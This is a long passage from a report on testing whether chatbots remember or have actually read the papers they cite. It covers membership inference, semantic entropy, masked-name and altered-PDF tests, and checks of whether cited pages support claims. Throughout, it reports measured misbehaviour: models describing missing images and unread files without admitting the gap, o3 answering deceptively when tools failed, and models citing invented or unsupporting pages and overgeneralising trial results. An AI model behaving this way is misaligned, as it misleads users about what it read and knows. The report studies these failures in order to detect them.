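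The researchers scored each method by its AUC, the probability that a random real title scores higher than a random invented one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For GPT-4, the indirect question reached 0.878 and the best direct question, asked ten times, reached 0.887. For ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B, the indirect question worked better than any direct one. Averaging the scores from the two kinds of question gave the best result for every model, but neither kind worked well on the smaller Llama models.

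The indirect question fails when an invented title suggests an obvious author. GPT-4 made up a book called "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and, all three times it was asked who wrote it, named Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real "Introduction to Operations Research". The question can also fail on real papers, because a model may remember a title but not its authors.

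The same method works for numbers. A tester can ask for the mindfulness trial's sample size in ten new conversations and see whether the answers agree. Rewording the question as well helps to find facts that the model has stored but does not always recall. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use this idea to classify errors in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*. They call a wrong answer a "semantic illusion" if some rephrasing, instruction or sampling setting produces the right one. If none does and the model never expresses doubt, they call it a confabulation, which is a narrower use of the word than in this report.

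About ten paraphrases were enough to give nearly the same labels as a full set of 30. But one success among many attempts is weak evidence of memory. For the typical question with a semantic illusion, only 13% to 17% of the paraphrases got the right answer, depending on the model. If a model guesses a different sample size each time, its chance of guessing 143 at least once rises from 0.5% with one attempt to about 5% with ten. If the question is about the direction of an effect, ten varied guesses would almost certainly include the right one. The tester should therefore count the successful attempts and compare that count with the count for the controls.

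### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy turns the agreement between repeated answers into a single number. Farquhar and colleagues usually take ten answers to the same question and group those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model or a smaller specialised program can judge. "Paris" and "It's Paris" go into one group. The spread over groups then gives the entropy, which *HalluScan* (2026) writes out for the version that needs only the answers:

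H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ = |Cₖ| / N.

N is the number of answers, Cₖ is the kth group, and pₖ is the share of answers in it. If a model gives "143" ten times, there is one group with p = 1, and H is 0. Suppose instead that it answers "120" four times, "100" three times, "80" twice and "143" once. Using natural logarithms,

H = 0.37 + 0.36 + 0.32 + 0.23 ≈ 1.28,

compared with a maximum of 2.30 for ten different answers.

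Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and question sets. Ordinary entropy, which treats every difference in wording as a disagreement, averaged 0.69. Semantic entropy also has a big advantage over detail questions, because a user can calculate it without knowing the right answer.

Grouping the answers takes judgement. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a model asked when a television service had launched sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The method put these answers in separate groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation. Answers of "143" and "about 140" would raise the same difficulty.

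A more serious weakness is that a model can give the same answer every time without remembering the source. *Semantic Energy* (2025) gives the example of a model that produces the same wrong answer five times, for which semantic entropy is zero. In practice, *HACK* (2025) found errors that semantic entropy rated as certain, and more of them at a lower temperature, which makes sampling less random. A model that guesses "120" every time, or always reports a benefit, also has a semantic entropy of zero. So although widely scattered answers are good evidence that a model lacks a usable memory of the number, identical answers still need to be checked against the paper or compared with controls.

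### Completing a passage or a masked name

Another way to test memory is to show the model part of a text and ask for the rest. In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) designed a version of this test that is hard to pass by guessing. They took 100 passages of 40 to 60 tokens from each of 571 works of fiction. Each passage contained a single name, which they masked. In one passage, from *Fifty Shades of Grey*, the narrator curses someone for not providing "a brief biography" of the man she is about to interview. GPT-4 correctly supplied the name "Kate". One of the researchers tried to guess the names from the passages alone and got none right. Answering "Mary" every time would have scored 0.6%.

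GPT-4 named the right character in 98% of the passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 76% of those from the first Harry Potter book, but averaged only 24% for novels published before 1923, 3.3% for later bestsellers and 2.6% for Pulitzer nominees. Among public-domain books, its score rose with the number of copies online, with a correlation of about 0.7 for search results. *OWL* (2025) ran a similar test and also found very high scores for well-known titles and scores near zero for less prominent ones.

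The method also correctly identified a book in a model's training data. BERT, an older language model, scored about zero on nearly every book but 13% on *Fifty Shades of Grey*. The researchers then found the novel in a collection of supposedly unpublished books that BERT had been trained on.

For the mindfulness trial, a tester could mask the number in "We recruited 143 undergraduates from two universities", much as Calderon and colleagues did in their encoding test. The rest of the passage must not reveal the number.

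Asking a model to complete longer passages is a less reliable test. The model may refuse to reproduce copyrighted text, and even if it doesn't, an exact continuation is a very strict requirement. When Duarte and colleagues tried this on books that two chatbots had probably been trained on, the success rates were between 0.8% and 8%, so a failure is only weak evidence that a model doesn't remember a text.

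A model may also complete a passage correctly without remembering it, because some text is easy to reconstruct. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, examined rare sequences that a model with 6.9 billion parameters could reproduce, apparently after seeing them only once. More than half followed a template whose variable parts were in the prompt. Others were slight variants of common texts, or followed a simple pattern such as a list of numbers. In some cases, an earlier version of the model could produce the sequence before it had appeared in training. When the researchers inserted new passages once, the model reproduced at most about 12 tokens in a row on average, even with training batches much smaller than normal. Methods sections of trial reports contain many standard sentences about informed consent and significance levels, so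 completing one is no sign that a model remembers the trial.

### Choosing the true passage among paraphrases

A model may be able to recognise a passage that it cannot reproduce. Duarte, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *DE-COP*, tested this with multiple-choice questions. Their method works as follows:

1. Take about 30 passages from a document and have a language model write three paraphrases of each.
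2. Ask the model under test which of the four versions is the original. Repeat the question with the options in all 24 possible orders, because models tend to favour certain letters.
3. Do the same for documents published after the training cutoff.
4. If the model does much better on the suspect document than on the recent ones, conclude that the document was in its training data.

The researchers first tried the method on 50 preprints, half from before 2022 and half from 2023. The AUC for telling the two groups apart was 0.91 for Claude 2.1, 0.74 for Mixtral and 0.73 for Llama 2 70B. On older books, ChatGPT chose the original 72% of the time and Claude 2.1 73%, compared with 25% for random choice. The two models scored only 31% and 39% on a version of the masked-name test with the same books.

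People who did the task chose correctly 34% of the time. They did slightly better on the recent books than on the old ones, which suggests that the old originals were not easier to tell from their paraphrases.

The result depends on which model writes the paraphrases. Claude's AUC on books was 0.95 when an earlier version of Claude wrote them and 0.88 when ChatGPT did. A model may therefore identify the original partly by ruling out text that resembles its own writing.

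The comparison between old and recent documents is a bigger problem, because the two groups can differ in ways unrelated to training. Das and colleagues examined an earlier set of books that Duarte and colleagues had extended. They found that a simple word-counting program could separate the old books from the recent ones with an AUC of 0.91, without using a language model. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar multiple-choice quiz on texts from inside and outside the training data, matched for vocabulary and, where possible, date. The quiz's average AUC was 0.49, which is about chance level.

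Even if the quiz works, it tests only whether a model recognizes wording. A model could pick out the trial's real abstract and still be unable to give the trial's sample size.

### Membership inference

Membership inference is the task of determining whether a text was in a model's training data. Most tests begin with the model's loss on the text, which is the average of −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model assigned to each token. Training lowers the loss on the texts it includes, so a low loss suggests that the text was in the training data.

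A common sentence like "All participants gave written informed consent" has a low loss whether or not the article containing it was in the training data. Some tests correct for this by comparing the loss with how well an ordinary compression program shrinks the text, or by looking only at the least likely tokens. A stronger correction is to subtract the loss of a second, similar model that never saw the text.

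Published membership tests, which try to tell whether a text was in a model's training data, often appeared to work because researchers compared older texts with newer ones. Das and colleagues examined eight datasets used to evaluate these tests, and on every one, simple programs that ignored the model beat the best published result. In one dataset, the training texts were older Wikipedia pages and the controls were pages from 2023 onwards. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a word-counting program identified 95% of the training texts, while the best membership test identified 43%. On a set of preprints, a program could beat the best published result by predicting that a paper was in the training data if it cited nothing from 2022 or later.

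*Leak It* (2026) found the same problem with the Wikipedia dataset. A program that never queried the model reached an AUC of 0.97, while testing whether the model could reproduce each text's true continuation gave an AUC of 0.52.

Shi and colleagues measured how well 18 membership tests still work when the training texts and unseen texts are better matched. They used OLMo 2, a family of models with published training data. The best AUC was 0.68, which both the old compression method and a much more complex one reached. For academic papers, the tests averaged 0.52. When the researchers dropped the matching and chose the training texts at random, the AUC of a single test on a single kind of text rose in some cases and fell in others, by as much as 0.42.

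### Counting the copies

In September 2026, Nik Khah replaced the usual yes-or-no label with an exact count of how often a sentence had appeared in training. The Pythia and OLMo 2 models have published training data, and a public index counts the exact copies of any sentence in either collection. Most of the test sentences came from the middle of six classic novels. For controls, Nik Khah mostly changed one word in a sentence and checked that the result never occurred in the data. The table shows how well the loss of OLMo 2 1B separated real sentences from controls.

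| Sentences | Copies in training data | Controls | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1–9 | Mostly one word changed | 0.66 |
| Ordinary | 10–99 | Mostly one word changed | 0.59 |
| Ordinary | 100–999 | Mostly one word changed | 0.57 |
| Famous lines | About 1,200 (median) | One word changed | 0.83 |
| The same famous lines | About 1,200 (median) | Newly written modern prose | 0.94 |

Among the ordinary sentences, the score did not rise with the number of copies, as it should have if the loss revealed memory. The last two rows use the same twelve famous lines, and one score is higher only because the controls are different.

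Even one-word edits are flawed controls. In over 90% of pairs, the model predicted the original better than the edited version, but the difference was about the same whether a sentence had appeared once or a hundred times. The novelists had chosen words that fit their sentences better than the replacements did, so the test measured word choice. A tester who shows a model the mindfulness trial's abstract beside a slightly altered copy could make the same mistake.

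Nik Khah ran each sentence through both model families, OLMo and Pythia, to avoid comparing different sentences. If exposure matters, a sentence that appears a hundred times in OLMo's training data and ten times in Pythia's should have a relatively lower loss in OLMo. Within each novel, the correlation between the difference in copies and the difference in loss was −0.08 for the models with about 7 billion parameters and −0.07 for those with about 13 billion, where −1 would be a perfect relationship. Only the result for the smaller pair was statistically significant. Exposure explained less than 1% of the variation in the loss difference.

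Famous lines leave a clearer trace, but they are common in both collections, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the copies from that of other things that make a line famous. The study covers short literary sentences, with only twelve famous lines and no model above 13 billion parameters. The effect of copies showed some sign of emerging at the largest size, so models of today's scale may behave differently.

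### A randomised experiment with scientific papers

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) reran the last stage of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B with added documents. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents, including many scientific preprints, and randomly chose one from each pair to add. They compared the resulting model with the original, which was trained on otherwise identical data.

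A single exposure had a small but consistent effect. In 85% of pairs, the inserted document gained more in probability than its partner. But the gains varied so much between documents that they hardly helped to identify any particular inserted document. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the main test detected 3.8% of the inserted documents. That test compared the new model with the original, which an outsider testing a commercial model would not have. Tests that used only the new model performed close to chance.

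Repetition made detection much easier. At the same false-alarm rate, the test detected 41% of preprints inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times, although each figure is based on only about 100 pairs. Nik Khah found no such improvement below a thousand copies. The most likely reasons for the difference are that Banaei and colleagues scored whole documents instead of short sentences and had a nearly identical model to compare with.

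The experiment also shows why controls must come from the same field. Even preprints that the researchers held out of the training data became more predictable, by 0.042 nats per token (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms), because the model had seen so many other preprints. Preprints that the researchers inserted into the training data gained only a further 0.023 nats per token. A test that compared preprints with forum posts could easily mistake familiarity with scientific writing for memory of a paper.

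### In the training data but not recalled

Even if a membership test proved that the mindfulness trial was in a model's training data, the model might be unable to state a single fact about it. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, one exposure raised the average probability of each token in a document by about 2.2%. An increase of that size would raise a 1 in 500 probability of "143" to 1 in 489. A surprising token such as a number may gain more than the average, but it would have to gain several hundred times as much before the model usually answered correctly.

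The trace also fades, and documents inserted near the start of the experiment kept at most 21% of their initial gain by the end. Membership inference is useful for disputes about copyright or contaminated benchmarks, but asking a model about a study is a better way to find out whether it remembers the study.

### What a model's own report is worth

A model's claim to remember a paper is some evidence that it does. GPT-4's direct answers ranked a real title above one it had invented in nearly nine out of ten pairs, which is the comparison AUC measures. But the smaller models did much worse, and a newer model is not necessarily reliable. In *PaperScorer*, GPT-5.5 was only 1.8 times as likely to claim to remember a decision it could have seen as one it could not have seen. If a claim to remember the mindfulness trial were equally informative, it would raise the probability that the model remembers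 the trial from 30% to only about 44%.

Questions about individual facts give similar results. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 minor public figures and extracted 150 claims from them. Semantic entropy predicted GPT-4's errors better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

*Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) found that the doubt a model expresses in words often does not match the variation in its answers, and linked this mismatch to overconfident errors. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that models can give a wrong answer with certainty even when they can produce the right one, and that certainty was a poorer guide to errors in models trained to follow instructions.

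Kim and colleagues tested 14 recent methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on two models. The detection methods flagged answers that openly expressed doubt more often than they flagged confident errors. For answers that expressed doubt, the doubt itself was the best signal. For confident errors that no rephrasing could correct, the most informative signals were in the model's internal states, which users of commercial chatbots cannot inspect. Expressed doubt is therefore a useful warning to readers, but a confident tone is very weak evidence that an answer is correct.

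### A protocol for readers

The following test needs only a chatbot and access to the papers. The detail questions alone take 840 short conversations, so they call for a script. A reader working by hand can ask each question about the recent papers only once, which reduces the number to 120.

1. Choose two exact details from the paper and write down the answers. Avoid round numbers and anything that follows from the title. To test memory beyond the abstract, choose details that appear only in the body.
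2. Collect 20 papers from the same field that first appeared in any form after the model's training cutoff, and find the same details in each. Make up 20 more titles and search for them to confirm that they don't exist.
3. Switch off web search, uploaded files and any feature that carries information over from earlier conversations.
4. Ask whether the model knows each paper, mixing the real, recent and invented ones. Give authors and years for all of them or for none.
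5. Ask for each detail in ten new conversations, using several wordings and allowing the model to say that it doesn't know. Then repeat the questions with an instruction to guess. Treat the recent papers in the same way.
6. Ask an indirect question, such as who wrote the paper, in three more conversations.
7. Count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, and compare them with the controls.

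| Result for the detail | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| Usually right, while answers about recent papers are almost always wrong | The model remembers a text that contains the detail |
| The same wrong answer every time | A stable guess, or an error in the training data |
| A different answer each time | No usable memory of the detail |
| Refusals, then mostly right when told to guess | The model remembers the detail but is cautious |
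| Refusals, then scattered guesses | No usable memory, and the model was right to decline |

Twenty controls are enough to expose a model that answers as if it had seen every paper, but not to show that lucky guesses are very rare. If a model answers all 20 recent papers wrongly on its first attempt, its true rate of lucky guesses could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, getting one sample size right raises the probability that the model remembers the paper from 30% to 65%. At a rate of 0.5%, it would raise it to 98%. Lowering the upper limit to 1% would take about 300 controls and bring the probability up to 96%. Asking for a second, unrelated detail takes less work. If the model gets both details right, and the two answers are independent, the probability rises to about 89% with only the original 20 controls.

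## Testing whether a model has read the document it cites

A test of a model's memory has to be run without files or web search. Most people who want a trial's sample size, however, upload the paper or ask the chatbot to find it. The model then only has to copy the number, but four things can still go wrong.

| What went wrong | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The document never arrived | The upload failed, and the model describes the trial from its file name | Mention an attachment that isn't there, or give a dead link |
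| Only part of it arrived | The model received the abstract but answers a question about dropouts | Ask something that only the body of the article can answer |
| The model answered from memory | The sample size in the file is 187, but the model answers 143 | Supply a copy with one number changed |
| The model misreported what it read | The model turns a result about 143 undergraduates into a claim about all students | Check each claim against the source |

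A user can't tell these failures apart from the answer alone. Some chatbots list the pages they opened, but the list doesn't show how much of the text reached the model or whether the model used it.

### Documents that never arrived

When an upload fails, the model may receive only the question and a file name. A name like "mindfulness_exam_anxiety_trial.pdf" is almost as informative as a title, so the model can guess a conclusion from it. A tester can check for this by asking what the attached trial found without attaching anything, or by giving a web address that doesn't work. The model passes if it points out that it has nothing to read. The paper should be invented, because a model may be able to answer questions about a famous paper from memory.

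Much of the evidence comes from tests that ask about missing images. For *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues wrote 200 questions about pictures, such as what type of fracture an X-ray shows, and put them to leading models without the pictures. They counted how often a model described the missing picture without expressing doubt or acknowledging that it was missing. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did so more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of a kind common in evaluations, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose nonexistent medical images, it named a disease more often than it called the image normal or gave no diagnosis.

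The test prompt shouldn't hint that something is missing. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored lower when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without saying so. They infer that the model works differently when it assumes it has an image. A tester who asks "Did you receive the file?" may therefore miss how the model behaves without that question.

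Training can greatly reduce the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test in which the company asked questions about charts but removed the charts. Its older model o3 answered deceptively 87% of the time, and GPT-5 with reasoning 9%. In a second test, closer to citing a paper, the questions required web browsing but the browsing tool did not work. The rates were 61% for o3 and 11% for GPT-5. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks with missing images and broken tools and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. The tests therefore resembled the training, and the high rates in *Mirage* suggest that its effect did not extend to every kind of missing image.

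The required answer format also matters. GPT-5.2 at first seemed more likely than its predecessors to answer questions about missing images. According to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), this was partly because some prompts demanded, for example, only an integer, so the model could not both follow the instruction and say that the image was missing. A user who asks for a sample size and adds "reply with the number only" creates the same conflict.

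Models sometimes cite web pages that they cannot have read because the pages never existed. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the web addresses that ten systems with search cited in answers to research questions. They looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and classed the address as invented if the archive had no copy. The share of invented addresses ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for Google's deep research agent, a system that runs many searches and writes a long report. Some of these pages may have existed, since the archive is incomplete.

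Deep research agents invented 10.7% of their web addresses and ordinary models with search invented 4.8%, but this doesn't show that agents are generally worse. Nearly three quarters of the agents' addresses came from Google's system, while OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5%. All ten systems are now well out of date. In a later experiment, Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking links, and each reduced its share of dead links to below 1%. Checking links is only a first step, because a model can cite a real page without having opened it.

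### Documents that arrived in part

A model may receive only the abstract because the article is behind a paywall, a program truncated a long file, or a search tool returns only short extracts. Publishers' websites also block automated requests. In a second set of 168,021 addresses, Rao and colleagues received an "access forbidden" error for 6.6% to 17.0%, depending on the model, mostly from academic publishers. Nearly all these pages opened in an ordinary browser. A research agent that gets the same error may read only a search extract yet cite the article as if it had read all of it.

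A tester can find out how much of the mindfulness trial the model received by asking about details from different parts of the paper. The sample size is in the abstract, the method of assigning students to groups is in the methods section, and the reasons students dropped out may appear only near the end. A model that answers only the first question correctly has probably received only the abstract. The tester should also ask the same questions without providing the paper, since a model could remember details from the later sections of a famous trial.

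A planted detail removes the need for that control. The tester adds a sentence to the last page, for example that the questionnaires were printed on green paper, and asks what colour the paper was. A correct answer almost certainly came from the end of the file, provided the colour is not an obvious guess. If the answer is wrong, the model may not have received the sentence, or may have received it and overlooked it. Asking the model to quote the last sentence of the file helps to distinguish these cases.

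### Changing 143 to 187

If a model gives the correct sample size with the trial's PDF in context, the number could have come from the file or from memory. A tester can distinguish the two by giving the model a copy of the PDF with a different sample size.

1. Ask the model for the sample size closed-book, in several new conversations. Memory can compete with the file only if the model has a number in memory.
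2. In a copy of the article, change 143 to 187 wherever it appears, and adjust the numbers that depend on it. Groups of 71 and 72 students become groups of 93 and 94.
3. Switch off web search, so that the model can't find the original.
4. Ask for the sample size in the file, using the altered copy in some conversations and the original in others.

| Answer with the altered copy | Likeliest explanation |
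|---|---|
| 187 | The number came from the file |
| 143 | The number came from memory, or from a place in the file that the tester forgot to change |
| 187, with a remark that the published trial had 143 participants | The model read the file and also remembers the trial |
| 120 | The model guessed, or picked up another number from the file |
| The model cannot find the sample size | The file did not arrive, or only part of it did |

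An answer of 187 shows that the model used one number from the file, but not that it read the rest. An answer of 143 is correct for the real trial but is still a failure, because the user asked about the file. In ordinary use this failure is invisible, since the file and the model's memory usually agree. It causes errors when they differ, for example when a user uploads a corrected version of an article and the model remembers the original.

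The result also depends on how much the model remembers. Suppose a tester alters the sample sizes in 100 trial reports, and the model gives the original figure for six of them. Suppose also that the model could recall only 20 of the original figures without the file. It then failed on 6% of all the reports, but on 30% of those where it could have answered from memory.

### Cancer trials with reversed results

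*Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification* (Windisch, 2026) applied a test of this kind to the direction of trial results. It used 250 randomised cancer trials published in seven major journals between 2005 and 2023. Three models had to classify each trial as positive or negative, depending on whether it had met its main goal. One version of the test reversed the result reported in the abstract, changing as little else as possible, and counted the reversed result as the correct answer.

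| What the model received | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| Title only | 82% | 88% | 79% |
| DOI only | 67% | 63% | 63% |
| Altered title and abstract | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| Altered title and abstract, with the original DOI | 99% | 97% | 95% |

The models nearly always followed the text they were given. Adding the original DOI could have led them to recall the real trial instead, but it lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point, or two or three trials, which could easily be chance.

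The study can't show how often the models had a memory of the trial to override. Given only the titles, they identified the results much more accurately than the 58% they would have scored by always answering "positive". Few titles gave the result away, since only 13 of the 250 had to be changed to reverse the result, so the models must have remembered some of the trials or made informed guesses.

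Most of Claude's errors on the altered abstracts were on trials that had actually failed. When the altered abstract reported a success, Claude classed about 8% of these trials as negative, and 10% when it also had the DOI. Remembering the real results would produce this pattern, but the editing might too, because Windisch mostly left the secondary outcomes unchanged, and in a failed trial these may still suggest failure.

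The test was also fairly easy, because an abstract usually states the main result prominently and often repeats it in the conclusion. A sample size in the middle of a methods section may have less influence on the answer. Windisch reviews earlier research, which found that models may favour memory over the supplied text when they are familiar with the subject. The small models in *Cited but Unused* sometimes did the same. The cancer study also allowed only one-word answers, so no model could point out that the abstract contradicted the published trial.

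A simpler check is to ask the same questions with and without the document. Asadi and colleagues found that four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks of questions about images and videos when they received no images. A high score on questions about a document is therefore weak evidence that the model used it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) examines whether vision models also answer without using the image when they have it.

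### Checking cited pages claim by claim

A model can also read a document and report it wrongly. To find such errors, a person or program splits the answer into individual claims, opens the source cited for each, and records whether the source supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes this check from checking whether the source exists and whether it is good enough for the reader's purpose.

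*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, a program that automates the check for medical answers. Doctors independently confirmed its results. Even models that could search sometimes gave valid links to pages that did not support their answers. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* describes an earlier version of the work, in which search eliminated invalid links but left up to 30% of statements unsupported. The models in both versions are now several generations old.

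Newer models have the same problem. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations. A program then checked whether each link worked, and a language model judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
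|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks on a few links and finds pages on the right topic still knows little about whether those pages support the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 did far better than the newer Opus 4.6.

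The scoring probably makes the models look worse than they are. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to every uncited sentence before it, including any it was not meant to support. When uncertain, the judge marked a claim as unsupported. For the relevance check, the judge received only the first 5,000 characters of each page, less than a typical article's introduction. If the same limit applied when it checked claims, it would have missed anything later in the text.

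Onweller and colleagues also varied how many searches and other tool calls two of the models could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. At every limit, at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were relevant. The researchers attribute the fall to information overload. Part of it may come from the scoring rule, if longer reports contain more uncited sentences. The scores at the limit of 2 may also rest on very few citations, since 11 out of 14 would give GPT-5.4's 79% and four out of five would give Claude's 80%.

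### Errors between reading and writing

Research agents often use separate programs to read a page and to write the sentence citing it. One copy of a model may summarise the page, another may turn several summaries into notes, and a third may write the report from the notes. The third copy may therefore cite a paper it has never seen, even though the first copy read it.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through three open-source systems of this kind. They compared sentences from each stage with the material that stage had received, rather than with the original web pages, which isolates the errors each stage adds. A sentence counted as a mistake if its input did not support it, if it relied on uncited material, or if its own citations were missing or incomplete.

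| Stage | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting passages from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summarising one page | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summarising all pages from a search | 62.0% | – | – |
| Writing research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Writing chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Assembling the final report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

The systems made few mistakes when they handled one page at a time and many more when they combined material. The stages also used different models, which accounts for some of the variation. TrajectoryKit, for example, ran entirely on a small open-weight model.

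Many of these mistakes were lost citations rather than false statements. In AI-Q, the agent that assembled the final reports introduced 85% of their errors, and about 31% of that agent's errors were claims that its input did not support. The researchers then told this agent not to use uncited information and gave it passages from the original pages instead of the notes. The share of claims with adequate citations rose by about five percentage points. These measurements are approximate because they cover 20 research questions and the automatic labels matched human reviewers' labels for 76% of 50 sentences.

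A user who needs one fact from the mindfulness trial is therefore better off giving the model only that article than asking for a report on mindfulness and looking for the trial in it.

### Summaries that go further than the study

Even with a single article, a model may report the result more broadly than its authors did. Peters and Chin-Yee, in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by 10 models with the abstracts and articles that the models had received. They looked for three changes:

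- from particular people to a whole category, as when "the students in the training group were less anxious" becomes "mindfulness helps students"
- from the past tense to the present, as when "reduced" becomes "reduces"
- from a finding to advice, as when "anxiety fell" becomes "universities should offer mindfulness training"

Of 100 abstracts from medical journals, 20 contained at least one such generalisation. The table shows how often the models' summaries of these abstracts contained one, first when the models were only asked for a summary, then when they were also told not to introduce inaccuracies.

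| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion across the models, with Claude as the exception. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, much as people told not to think of something tend to think of it, but they did not test this. They tried only one wording, so a more specific request, such as to keep the past tense and name the participants, might work better.

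The researchers also had models summarise 100 full medical articles that specialists had already summarised for doctors in the digest NEJM Journal Watch. The specialists' summaries generalised about as often as the articles did, but the odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the specialists'.

The standard is so strict that the mindfulness trial's own title, "Mindfulness training reduces exam anxiety in undergraduates", would count as a generalisation. Not every generalisation is a serious error, but some matter more than this one. One trial found that two doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, leaving out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks.

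The newest models in that study date from early 2025. Hirsch and colleagues offer some evidence on a later one, GPT-5 nano, which wrote MS-Agent's summaries of single pages and made a mistake in 0.9% of 110 sentences. But they tested whether the page supported each sentence, and a judge might accept "mindfulness reduces exam anxiety" as supported by a trial in which it did. The low rate therefore doesn't show that newer models have stopped overgeneralising.
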